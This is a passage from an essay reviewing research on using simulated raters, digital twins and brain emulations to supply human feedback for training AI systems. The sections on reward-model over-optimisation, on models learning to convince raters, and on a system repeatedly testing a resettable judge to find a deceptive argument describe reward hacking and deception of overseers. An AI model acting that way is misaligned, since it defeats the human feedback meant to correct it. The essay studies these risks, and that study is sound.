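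Ahn and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose simulations easily beat guessing the most common answer. The studies scored answers differently, with one counting exact matches and the other measuring distance, but the choice of questions probably matters more. The twins recovered question-specific differences amounting to 13.4% of the variation between people on ten questions about government policies, but only 0.4% on 29 questions about other things. The General Social Survey has many questions about politics, religion and family, which are what people talk about in a two-hour interview. A model seems able to predict someone's opinions on subjects close to those it has information about, but not much else.

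Better models have not fixed this so far. Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro predicted no better than GPT-4.1. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer someone's personality from text she had written. Their predictions also mostly stayed near the population average, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

Further training can help, but only on familiar questions. Park and colleagues reached 75.2% by training a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions used in the test. Ahn and colleagues found that a model trained on 170 social science experiments explained 7.6% of the differences between people in those experiments and 0.7% in experiments it had not seen. A developer who wants raters for questions that nobody has answered can't use this method, because it requires asking people first.

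The study closest to ordinary RLHF is *PRISM-X* (2026), which had a model predict how 497 people would rank the AI systems they had talked to. Over 1,855 trials, the model's predictions were better than chance, but they agreed with people less than people agreed with themselves.

How much this matters depends on what the developer wants. A developer training a chatbot for the general public may be satisfied with the average opinion, so a model that can predict the average is useful even if it can't tell one person from another. But the twins weren't especially good at predicting averages either. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer to a new question was about as accurate as the average answer of ten real people. Adding more twins would not help, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

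### Predicting a choice and making one

All these simulations began with a language model trained for general use. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained one specifically on human behaviour. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments, which included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and used the transcripts to adapt Meta's Llama model into one they called Centaur.

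Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the experiment's instructions and everything she has done so far. Binz and colleagues tested it on people whose data they had kept out of training. If we convert their logarithmic scores to probabilities, Centaur typically gave 64% to the choice the person made. The original Llama gave 56%, and psychologists' specialised models gave 57%. Centaur also did better than Llama on kinds of experiment missing from its training data, such as tests of logical reasoning. These comparisons with other models don't show how close Centaur came to a person's own consistency.

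In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) object that predicting someone's next choice is much easier than behaving like her. Suppose a player has two slot machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, but after 50 turns the odds swap. Most people notice after a few losses and change machines. A rule that predicts the player will repeat her last choice is right nearly every time, because it is wrong only when she switches. But if the rule is used to play the game, it tends to stay with the first machine after the swap and loses.

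When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play such a game by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. It also made more mistakes than people on a card-sorting test it had not been trained on.

Binz and colleagues had already let Centaur act by itself, with better results. In a game that tests when people explore unfamiliar options, Centaur scored 54 points on average and people scored 53. Namazova and colleagues used the same game but looked at how choices changed with the number of turns remaining. People explore more when they have time to use what they learn, but Centaur's choices did not show this. It scored about the same as people without playing the way they do.

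To simulate a rater comparing two short answers, a model only has to predict one choice. Simulating a two-hour review of a computer program means predicting hundreds of choices about what to look at next, with no human steps in between to correct the simulation if it goes wrong. Good results on quick comparisons are therefore weak evidence that a model could supply deliberative judgement.

### When the rater and the system make the same mistakes

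Critics of AI feedback also worry that the system in training and the model that rates it may have learned from the same text, and that one company may have trained both. If both models have learned the same error, the rater will rate the system's mistake as correct.

Suppose a system gives a bad answer to 10% of questions, and its rater misjudges 10% of answers. If their errors are unrelated, the rater will miss a tenth of the bad answers, or 1% of all answers. If the rater misjudges exactly the answers the system gets wrong, it will miss every bad answer, and training won't remove any of them. The rater is 90% accurate in both cases, so the developer can't tell from its accuracy alone which case she is in.

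There is some evidence of shared errors. Dubois and colleagues found that their simulated raters favoured answers from the model they were built on. In the final comparison, the raters built on OpenAI's models preferred GPT-4 to the reference model 79% of the time, while people preferred it 70% of the time. For ChatGPT, the figures were 61% and 53%. However, the raters scored an older OpenAI model lower than people did, so a bias towards the company's style can't explain all the differences.

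Peng and colleagues found a bias that could matter more for value learning. Their twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the real people were, and saw targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on their privacy. A developer who used such raters would overestimate how much people want AI systems to decide for them.

These measurements don't establish how serious the problem is for the most capable models. AlpacaFarm used GPT-4 to judge a far weaker model with 7 billion parameters, and Dubois and colleagues say their method assumes a rater much more capable than the system in training. The developer of the most capable model has no such rater and would need to know how often a model overlooks the mistakes of closely related models. Neither AlpacaFarm nor the twin studies tested this directly.

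Defenders can point out that human raters share errors too. Both the crowd workers and the simulated raters in AlpacaFarm preferred longer answers. A developer can also have people judge a small sample and use it to correct the model's results. Suppose simulated raters prefer the shorter answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. The developer also asks people to judge 500 of those pairs. People prefer the shorter answer in 62% of the 500, and the simulated raters prefer it in 71%. The simulated figure is 9 points too high on the sample, so the developer lowers the overall estimate from 70% to 61%.

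In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of this kind of correction. It works well against consistent bias. On questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, using 500 human answers to correct GPT-5.4's estimates reduced their average error from 26 points to less than 4.

But the developer hoped to ask fewer people, and correction does little to make that possible. The corrected estimate depends on the human sample, so it is still subject to that sample's uncertainty. The simulated answers reduce this uncertainty only if they also predict which people will be above or below the average. They can reduce the variance by at most a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between simulated and human answers, so a correlation of 0.7 could halve the variance, while one of 0.1 could reduce it by only 1%.

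Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.028 across 12 experiments based on Twin-2K-500. In one of them, on how the wording of a choice affects people's decisions, the twins showed roughly the right average effect, but the correlation was 0.003. The researchers then tested whether twins could make up for the missing people in a study that had recruited 10% too few. At the studies' actual sizes, the twins never did so in 500 attempts for each experiment. Even in the best case, with unlimited simulated answers, a researcher would have needed 93% of the people.

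Newer models did better on the questions about the two parties, where a person's own party is an obvious clue to her answer. GPT-5.4 reached an average correlation of 0.22, but the largest reduction in variance for any model was 6.9%. These results come from survey experiments. Simulated raters may save more human work on comparisons of chatbot answers, where AlpacaFarm's raters predicted the majority's choice about as well as another person could.

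## The view that more signal is not what is missing

Better questions, emulated people and simulated raters would all increase the supply of judgement. Some critics think AI systems would still go wrong, for any of three reasons. People's behaviour may fit several goals equally well, however much of it a system observes. Raters may share the same mistakes, so a system trained on more ratings would learn those mistakes more thoroughly. Language models may already represent what people value, which would leave only the problem of getting them to act on it.

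### Behaviour that fits opposite goals

An observer who wants to infer someone's goals from her actions needs some idea of how her goals lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link the planner. It includes all her reasoning skill and all her biases. The observer sees only the actions that her goals and planner produce together.

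Suppose a woman finds a wallet and returns it to its owner. Here are four explanations, with the value that each says she places on returning the wallet, leaving it where it is and keeping it:

| Explanation | Return | Leave | Keep | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent planner, goal R | 2 | 0 | −1 | Takes the option with the highest value |
| Perverse planner, goal −R | −2 | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the lowest value |
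| Fixed habit, no goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | Returns wallets whatever the values are |
| Goal of doing whatever she does | 1 | 0 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value |

All four explanations predict that she returns the wallet. An AI trying to help her would return more wallets if it believed the first explanation and keep them if it believed the second.

More observation would not reveal a person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation. They show that even then, for any goal, some planner (a way of turning goals into actions) would produce her behaviour. They also draw on an earlier result that, whatever an AI then does, there is some goal it cannot rule out under which its plan falls short of the best one by at least half as much as the worst possible plan would.

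When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Turning the competent planner with goal R into the perverse planner with goal −R takes two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. The explanation with no goal is among the shortest, because any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour and this one contains little else.

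A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals and errors would have to include thousands of facts like that. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. The near-tie between R and −R does not depend on it, but does assume that nobody chose the programming language to favour one answer.

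The same thing can happen harmlessly in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a hypothetical rival to general relativity that makes exactly the same predictions. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, but engineers could use either one for every calculation. The choice between goals matters a great deal, however, because an AI acts on the goal and not just on the prediction.

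### How much a modest assumption can do

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies only to an observer who assumes nothing about how people reason, and no developer is in that position. Someone who assumes that people serve their own goals more often than they frustrate them can rule out the perverse planner. Boltzmann rationality and RLHF both include this assumption. A rater who picks the better answer 84% of the time supplies as much information per comparison as one who picks the worse answer 84% of the time, and a developer can tell which kind she has hired only by assuming something about raters.

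A milder ambiguity remains even if people reason well. Suppose an observer assumes that a nurse gains 10 points whenever she presses "up" in the hospital lift and loses 10 whenever she presses "down". She goes up as often as she comes down, so the points cancel and her predicted behaviour is the same as without them. But if the lift got stuck on the ground floor, an AI trying to earn her points would have her press "up" all day. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), such adjustments fit the evidence however rich the data are.

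A little outside knowledge removes the imaginary points. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) proves that, for a nearly rational person, knowing the value of one action in each situation is enough to identify the reward. Here, it would be enough for the observer to know that waiting on the ground floor and pressing "down" on the ward are worth nothing in themselves.

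Economists face the same ambiguity and still get useful answers. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had changed so little that past data could not show what a cut would do, so economists inferred drivers' preferences from how they owned and traded cars. They then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Their answer depends on the assumption that drivers choose cars fairly sensibly, which most people would accept.

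How close to the truth must such assumptions be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with a discouraging result. For tasks with a continuous range of actions, they can always construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but whose goals the observer gets badly wrong. The trick is to give her strange habits at precisely the moments the observer happens to see, so she is unlikely to resemble anyone real. For people whose choices respond to their goals in a more regular way, Hong and colleagues prove that the damage is limited:

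average squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far her actual behaviour differs from what the observer assumes, and c measures how strongly her choices depend on her goals. Halving D halves the limit. They need to assume, roughly, that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone to switch to vanilla. This held for many natural biases in their tests, but it fails in a simple navigation problem they describe.

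This addresses the worry that a slightly wrong model of people would be useless, but not Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data point to a single goal.

Some biases even help an observer who knows about them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can reach either of two rewards only by passing close to a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so her behaviour does not show which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers.

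An observer can also try to learn someone's biases along with her goals. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people with five kinds of bias. Learning the bias worked better overall than assuming either perfect or Boltzmann-rational choices. Assuming perfect choices did badly whenever the simulated person made random slips, and assuming Boltzmann-rational choices did badly when she made none. But the learning still needed a starting point, and Hong and colleagues cite the study for its conclusion that learning biases without any prior knowledge is difficult.

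Another option is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports studies on whether researchers can get people to express their preferences in the way an algorithm expects. That could reduce mismatches, but somebody still has to decide which way of answering is right.

People don't fully agree on these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambling, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can also change how people describe their own values. Asking more people would show how widely they share an assumption, but not whether it is correct.

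*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes that an AI play safe by choosing the option with the best worst-case value across all the goals that still fit the evidence. If R and −R were both possible, returning the wallet could be worth as little as −2 and keeping it as little as −1, while leaving it would be worth 0 in either case, so the AI would leave it on the pavement. The method is more useful once some assumption has ruled out −R, because the remaining goals then have more in common.

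### What a look inside the brain would add

The operator of an emulation could inspect its mechanism as well as its behaviour, which might seem to avoid the whole problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possibility using a game of poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, think from his manner that he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by losing. Her call is consistent with both goals, although they are exact opposites in this hand.

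Alice's program might calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above 50%, or calculate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below 50%. Anyone who could read the program would know which it did, but only because its variables have names like "board" and "card estimate", which the reader trusts to be accurate. A brain scan has no such names, so a researcher would have to decide which activity counts as wanting something and which as expecting it, and she would need assumptions about people's goals to do so.

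This may be too pessimistic. Dividing a mechanism into goals and beliefs is often the easiest way to predict what it will do. If you know that a hockey team wants the puck in its opponents' net, you can predict what it will do when the teams change ends, without relearning its habits. Neuroscientists will have to find out whether brains divide up in a similar way. If they do, a scan would help a good deal, but wanting and believing may be too closely connected in the brain to separate cleanly.

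The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* imagines an observer with more information about human behaviour than any emulation project is likely to provide. The observer can put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of how he got there, and see what he does. In the comments, the essay's author still insists that the observer needs a good model of human mistakes if the AI is to do better than people do alone. One reader suggested trusting people only when they say how they want their lives to go. The author thought this better than most models of human error, but replied that people can be wrong about that too. For instance, they say they want to be free from manipulation, when they might be better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about.

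An operator who only wants verdicts from an emulation can ask it questions, as she would a living rater, without labelling its neurons. But its answers are the same kind of evidence as a living rater's, and she needs the same assumptions to interpret them.

### Mistakes that more raters would reinforce

Collecting more judgements cancels out random mistakes but not the ones raters share. Suppose a flattering answer is worse than a plain one, but each rater has a 60% chance of preferring it. The majority of 101 raters will then prefer the worse answer 98% of the time. Raters do seem to share such biases. Lambert lists a taste for flattery among them, and the crowd workers in AlpacaFarm preferred longer answers.

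*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses a more worrying version of the problem, in which whatever best predicts people's ratings must also predict their mistakes. A system might, for example, be weighing two explanations for 1,000 comparisons, that raters prefer the true answer or that they prefer the more convincing one. Under both explanations, raters slip at random 5% of the time. In 950 comparisons the more convincing answer is also the true one, so these don't favour either explanation. In the other 50, raters chose a false answer that sounded convincing. Each of those multiplies the odds in favour of the second explanation by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and all 50 together multiply them by about 10⁶⁴. After only 20 comparisons with one such mistake, the factor would have been 19. The extra data have made the system almost certain that it should aim to convince people.

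It isn't always clear that a shared taste is a mistake. In a lecture on preference data, Lambert says that we fall back on preferences when a question has no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Someone who enjoys a compliment may really value it. A developer who counts her enjoyment as an error has to assume something about what she wants, which is again the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

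If raters would agree on reflection that they had been fooled, the remedy is better judgement. A student who spends five hours checking a lecture will no longer be impressed by the lecturer's confidence. Emulated people could supply many such slow judgements, so shared error is a reason to use emulated reviewers with two hours rather than emulated raters with five minutes. More time won't fix everything, because a person who likes flattery may still like it after two hours, and so would an emulation of her.

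### Pushing a reward model too far

A reward model's flaws do most harm when training pushes hard for high scores. Suppose a developer has a model write several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The top scorer among four answers is usually good, but the top scorer among 8,000 may have won because of a flaw in the reward model, such as a tendency to overrate long lists. This is how over-optimisation, the problem that appeared in AlpacaFarm, can make answers worse while their scores keep rising.

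Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Because people would have had to supply an enormous number of labels, the researchers used a "gold-standard" reward model in their place. Other reward models learned from its labels, and a language model then trained against those. Its gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

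R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where R is the gain in gold score, d measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The gain is greatest when log d = a/b − 1 and has vanished when log d = a/b. Whatever the constants are, a developer who trains to e times the best distance, or about 2.7 times, ends up with answers no better than the ones she started with.

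Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The same curve fitted their results, with GPT-4 as the judge. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Hou and colleagues' experiment, in which reward scores kept climbing after results on mathematics tests had nearly stopped improving, looks like a milder case.

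Would more judgements help? Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

greatest gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is how far the developer lets the model move from its starting point, on a scale that corresponds to d². The rule comes from treating training as a search for the best of many random candidates. For example, the tallest of 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the tallest of 10,000 only about 3.9. The developer can learn about at most two new candidates from each comparison, so the benefit of more comparisons grows just as slowly.

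They tested the rule on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, judged by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. The rule explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best gain, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm of M fitted about as well for the smallest reward models, and both fitted far better than a straight line.

If the rule holds for larger numbers of comparisons, going from a million to a billion would raise the greatest possible gain by only 22%. The thousandfold saving that Asghari and colleagues project for active learning would then be less valuable than it sounds, because the 999 million comparisons it saves would have added little. But the rule assumes that the developer picks the pairs in advance, without using earlier answers, and Aouad and colleagues leave both active learning and tests with human raters to future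 work.

These experiments support collecting more judgements up to a point. A developer with more comparisons can train for longer before quality falls, since the best value of K rises with log M. But in each experiment the gold model or GPT-4 was right by definition, and more data brought the reward model closer to that judge's verdicts. When the judges are people who like flattery, more data will still bring the reward model closer to their verdicts, but it won't bring those verdicts closer to what they really value.

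### Whether the system already knows

A language model is trained on far more text about what people value than raters could ever provide, including novels, court judgments, sermons, advice columns and many arguments on the internet. If it still behaves badly, the reason may be that its training rewarded something other than acting on those values. For example, a model can correctly predict that a customer would be furious to discover a hidden charge and recommend the charge anyway.

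InstructGPT's success fits this account. Raters preferred a small InstructGPT model, trained with a modest amount of feedback, to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large and must have contained more knowledge. That feedback was far too little to describe human values, but it may have been enough to train the model to use the right parts of its existing knowledge.

If so, developers would not need a working emulation of a person as a reference copy of human values either. To find out what people care about, they could ask language models, or interview, survey and run experiments with living people. These methods are cheaper than building an emulation, and they don't require slicing up anyone's brain for scanning. Since people's values differ, one emulation would not be enough, and each additional point of view would require another scan. Anything neuroscience discovers about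 how values form would probably also be available long before the first emulation was finished. An emulation might still add a little, or prove more useful in the long run than during the years when developers are first building very capable systems.

How well models predict people depends on the question. Park and colleagues' simulated people came close to the real people they were based on when the subject was politics, religion or family, but not when it was sharing money with strangers. The specially trained model that Ahn and colleagues tested explained hardly any of the differences between people in experiments it was not trained on.

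Prediction is therefore weakest in new situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a general reason for this. Past behaviour does not settle what an agent believes about the world or what it wants, so two agents that have always acted alike may act differently once circumstances change. Human writing has a similar limit as a guide to human values, because most of it concerns situations people have already met.

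Even a system with accurate information about what people value may not act on it, and the feedback meant to make it do so may reward the wrong thing. A model trained on a great deal of text about people can predict both what is good for them and what pleases them. If raters are sometimes fooled, their comparisons will favour pleasing them, and a more knowledgeable model will be better at it. A few thousand very careful judgements might help more than millions of quick ones, and developers could pay living people for that many.

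Emulated people would be most useful on questions that nobody has thought about for long. Suppose a government had to decide whether 1,000 copies of one person should have 1,000 votes. A language model could summarise what a few philosophers have written, but it would have no settled public opinion to predict. An emulated person could spend a month thinking about the question, although she would be unlikely to be impartial, since the decision could affect her own voting power.

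## What copies of a person add to what the person has already said

Running 1,000 copies of an emulated person may produce 1,000 new judgements or the same judgement 1,000 times. The result depends on what the copies are asked and whether they contain any evidence about the original person beyond her earlier answers.

### Many votes on one question

How much voting helps depends on how many of their mistakes the raters share. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the raters all go wrong on the same questions. According to a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, n raters are then worth only

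n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and stops rising. At ρ = 0.3, 1,000 copies are worth about 3.3 independent raters, and a million copies are worth no more.

The correlation between the errors of copies of one person would probably be higher than 0.3. Suppose a rater picks the better answer 84% of the time, and repeats her verdict on 90% of questions when she sees them again after forgetting them. The correlation between her errors on the two occasions is then 0.63. It would fall to 0.3 only if she contradicted herself on 19% of questions.

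| Copies voting on one question | Worth if ρ = 0.3 | Worth if ρ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

Nobody can yet measure how much the errors of emulated people would overlap, but researchers have measured this for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been unrelated. By Kohli's rougher estimate, ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same kind of task.

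The mistakes of more capable judges aren't necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies, each of which was right on 91% to 93% of comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The study's closest equivalent to copies was a pair of models that differed only in the random seed used in training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Copies of an emulation would start out much more alike than those two models.

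A developer would therefore learn more by giving the copies different questions. A thousand copies voting on one pair of answers can supply at most one bit, while a thousand copies each judging a different pair could supply up to 360 bits if they were as accurate as the InstructGPT contractors. The true figure would be lower, because copies of a person who overrates long answers would overrate them on every pair.

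### What a model can get out of a record

A simulated rater can also answer a thousand different questions. But its answers come from a record of what the person has said or done, together with whatever the model knew beforehand. A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what they can reveal about her. Let X be her values, D the record, and Z anything that a computer produces from D alone. Then

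I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces doubt about another. No amount of computing can get more information about her out of the record than it contains.

The commuter chose the toll road on four mornings out of five, which put the odds at about 20 to 1 that she valued an hour of her time at $18 rather than $12. If someone fitted a model to those five mornings and used it to generate 1,000 more, the model would pick the toll road on about 71% of them. An observer who mistook these for real mornings would calculate odds of about 10¹⁸⁰ to 1. The correct odds would still be 20 to 1, because she has only been observed on five mornings.

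*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi, 2026) proves a similar result for estimating an unknown quantity, and concludes that synthetic data are best understood as a way of adding prior knowledge. For instance, programmers who train an image classifier on rotated copies of its photographs are teaching it that turning an object on its side doesn't change what it is. Similarly, a developer could copy every comparison, swapping the order of the two answers but keeping the same winner. This would teach the reward model that order should not matter, but that knowledge would come from the developer, not the raters.

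Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, extend the inequality to cover outside knowledge, which they call S:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The last term is the information about X that S adds to D. For a simulated rater, S is mostly what the language model has learned about other people. If the record shows that the commuter is a nurse on night shifts, the model can guess that she would pay for a quiet bedroom. That may be a good guess, but the model would make the same guess about any other nurse with the same record.

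Several recent experiments fit this account. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, had three language models predict people's missing answers to surveys about new kinds of vehicle. The predictions got worse as the models received fewer of each person's real answers. In one survey, they were eventually no better than those of a simple method that relied on finding a similarly worded question. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, simulated 500 members of a long-running German survey and found that models predicted a person's other answers more accurately from her raw answers than from a written summary of them. A summary can only lose information, though its format may also have been harder for the models to use.

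A language model's general knowledge doesn't always add much either. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models as survey respondents. The best scored 0.81 for how realistic its answers were, about the same as the 0.82 for a statistical model fitted to other people's answers. Real answers from the people being simulated scored 0.89.

But the inequality limits only how much information the labels contain, not how easy that information is to use. A small reward model could not interpret a two-hour interview, but it could learn from 100,000 labels produced by a large model that had read the transcript. Simulated raters can therefore be very useful when a developer has information about people that it has not fully used. They cannot settle a question if neither the record nor the model's general knowledge bears on it.

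Copies of a person may also make matters worse if the general knowledge they draw on is wrong. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) proves that a statistical guarantee covering every possible source of synthetic data is no help, because a method that ignored the synthetic data could always do at least as well. A developer therefore needs some reason to think the simulated people resemble the real ones.

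### What a scan adds

A brain scan is new evidence about a particular person, so labels from an emulation can reveal opinions that she has never expressed. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) used language models, without such evidence, to predict individuals' answers in an American health survey. The models could not distinguish between people with the same demographic profile, although those people differed in their tastes, cooking skills and circumstances. Scans of two such people would differ, and their emulations might give different answers to a question that neither had considered.

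The inequality applies to emulations too, so an emulation's verdicts can't contain more information about the person than the scan and the builders' general knowledge of brains provide together. If the scan missed the strength of some connections and the builders filled in typical values, the emulation would be partly a simulation of an average person, and its verdicts would be wrong in much the same way as a simulated rater's. But a good scan would hold far more information about the person than any list of her answers, so the developer could learn much more about her before reaching the limit.

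Running the emulation adds no information about the original person beyond what the scan contains, but it is still necessary because nobody could read her opinion of a new medical policy directly from a map of her brain. Unlike a simulated rater, which has little evidence about the person, an emulation may have plenty, but using that evidence takes a lot of computing.

### Experiments that need a resettable copy

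An operator who can return an emulation to an earlier state can also ask questions in ways that are impossible with a living person, for example to test whether the order of two answers affects the verdict. A living rater who has compared a polite letter with a firm one will remember her verdict when she sees them in the opposite order. An operator could instead show the letters to two copies, in a different order for each, with neither copy knowing about the other. If the copies disagreed about which letter was better, the developer could record a tie.

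Keeping only the verdicts that pass such checks might not improve training much. In experiments with a simulated walking figure, Metcalf and colleagues found no meaningful gain from training only on the comparisons where their 50 raters agreed most. However, they measured agreement between people, not how consistent each person was.

Copies could also deliberate at length many times from the same starting point, which a living person can do only once. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether doctors should warn a patient's relatives about a hereditary disease when the patient has forbidden it. An operator could give 20 copies of one person a month each to think about it, with different books to read and different experts to talk to. If 19 of them reached the same conclusion, the person's considered view would not depend much on which books and experts she happened to consult. If they split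 11 to 9, there may be no single answer to what she would think on reflection.

Finally, an operator could change one fact and leave everything else the same. Two copies of a doctor might read identical files on a patient who needs a kidney, except that he is 40 in one file and 70 in the other. Asking one living doctor about both patients would show her what the test was about, and asking two doctors would mix the effect of age with the differences between the doctors. If each copy gives the patient a priority score, the variance of the difference between their scores is

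2σ²(1 − ρ)

where σ² is the variance of a single score and ρ is now the correlation between the two scores. At ρ = 0.9, one pair of copies gives as precise an answer as ten pairs of unrelated doctors. The similarity that makes copies nearly worthless as extra voters makes them very good for experiments, although the answer applies only to the doctor who was scanned.

Language models can also be reset, and researchers already run such experiments on them. *Plausible but Not Valid* changed one demographic detail of a simulated respondent at a time. Changing the respondent's gender affected the models' answers in ways that data from real people did not support. An experiment on a simulated rater may therefore reveal the model's stereotypes about a person rather than how that person thinks.

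### A judge who can be tried again and again

Resetting has a serious disadvantage, because it lets a system in training try thousands of answers on the same judge in the same state of mind until one fools her. If one answer in 10,000 contains a misleading argument that she would fall for, the system has a 63% chance of finding one within 10,000 attempts and a 99% chance within 50,000. It can then reuse that argument, because she never remembers hearing it. A living reviewer might become suspicious and warn her colleagues.

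A system may learn to deceive the person judging it even if nobody designed it to. Li and colleagues suggest that training tends to pick up whichever pattern earns reward most simply, which may be a trick that works on her.

Letting the judge learn from experience would make her harder to fool in the same way twice, but her standards might then drift. Li and colleagues trained a model to decide whether answers met a user's unstated requirements, then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. The answers stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer in every round and eventually rejected nearly all. They recommend keeping the judge fixed. That would prevent this drift in her standards but leave her weaknesses in place for the system to find.

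A developer could search for those weaknesses first and brief the copies about them. She could also have a second emulated person check a sample of the verdicts. The second person should be quite different from the first, because the check would catch less if they shared blind spots. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

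### Whom to copy

Differences between people matter even more when the developer wants to know what the public values. Suppose 60% of a population supports a policy and 40% opposes it, and a developer has emulations of five people chosen at random. There is a 32% chance that most of the five oppose the policy, and running 100,000 copies of each would not change that. Weighting their answers wouldn't solve the problem either. If all five were engineers from the same city, no weighting would show what farmers think.

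Real volunteers would not be a random sample, because few people would agree to have their brains scanned in that much detail. Even InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors were a narrow group. A project that could afford only five scans would have to make a value judgement about whom to copy.

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth avoids the problem of choosing whom to copy by rejecting the idea of "human values". He wants each AI aligned with one particular person, who is then the obvious person to copy. His answer does not help a developer whose product serves millions of people who disagree.

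Simulated raters are easier to vary than emulated people, since a developer can describe a farmer to a language model without scanning one. But a group of simulated raters can look diverse because their biographies differ, while their opinions all follow from the same few kinds of fact in those biographies. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports on 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on a real participant in a survey of 28 European countries. The real people's attitudes varied in nearly ten independent ways, and the simulated people's in about five.

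### Tests on judgements nobody has used yet

The best way to find out whether extra labels contain anything new is to test whether they improve predictions of human judgements that weren't used to produce them. In the closest test so far, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on 45,000 comparisons made by users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and on 110,000 comparisons labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

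Adding the Gemini labels did not help at first. The reward model trained on human comparisons alone predicted the test judgements best, and the one trained only on Gemini's labels did poorly. Driss and colleagues then weighted each training example, adjusting the weights to improve predictions on a separate, trusted set of a few thousand examples. With weighting, the mixture of human and Gemini labels did better than human labels alone. The Gemini labels did contain useful information, but separating it from the rest required the trusted set.

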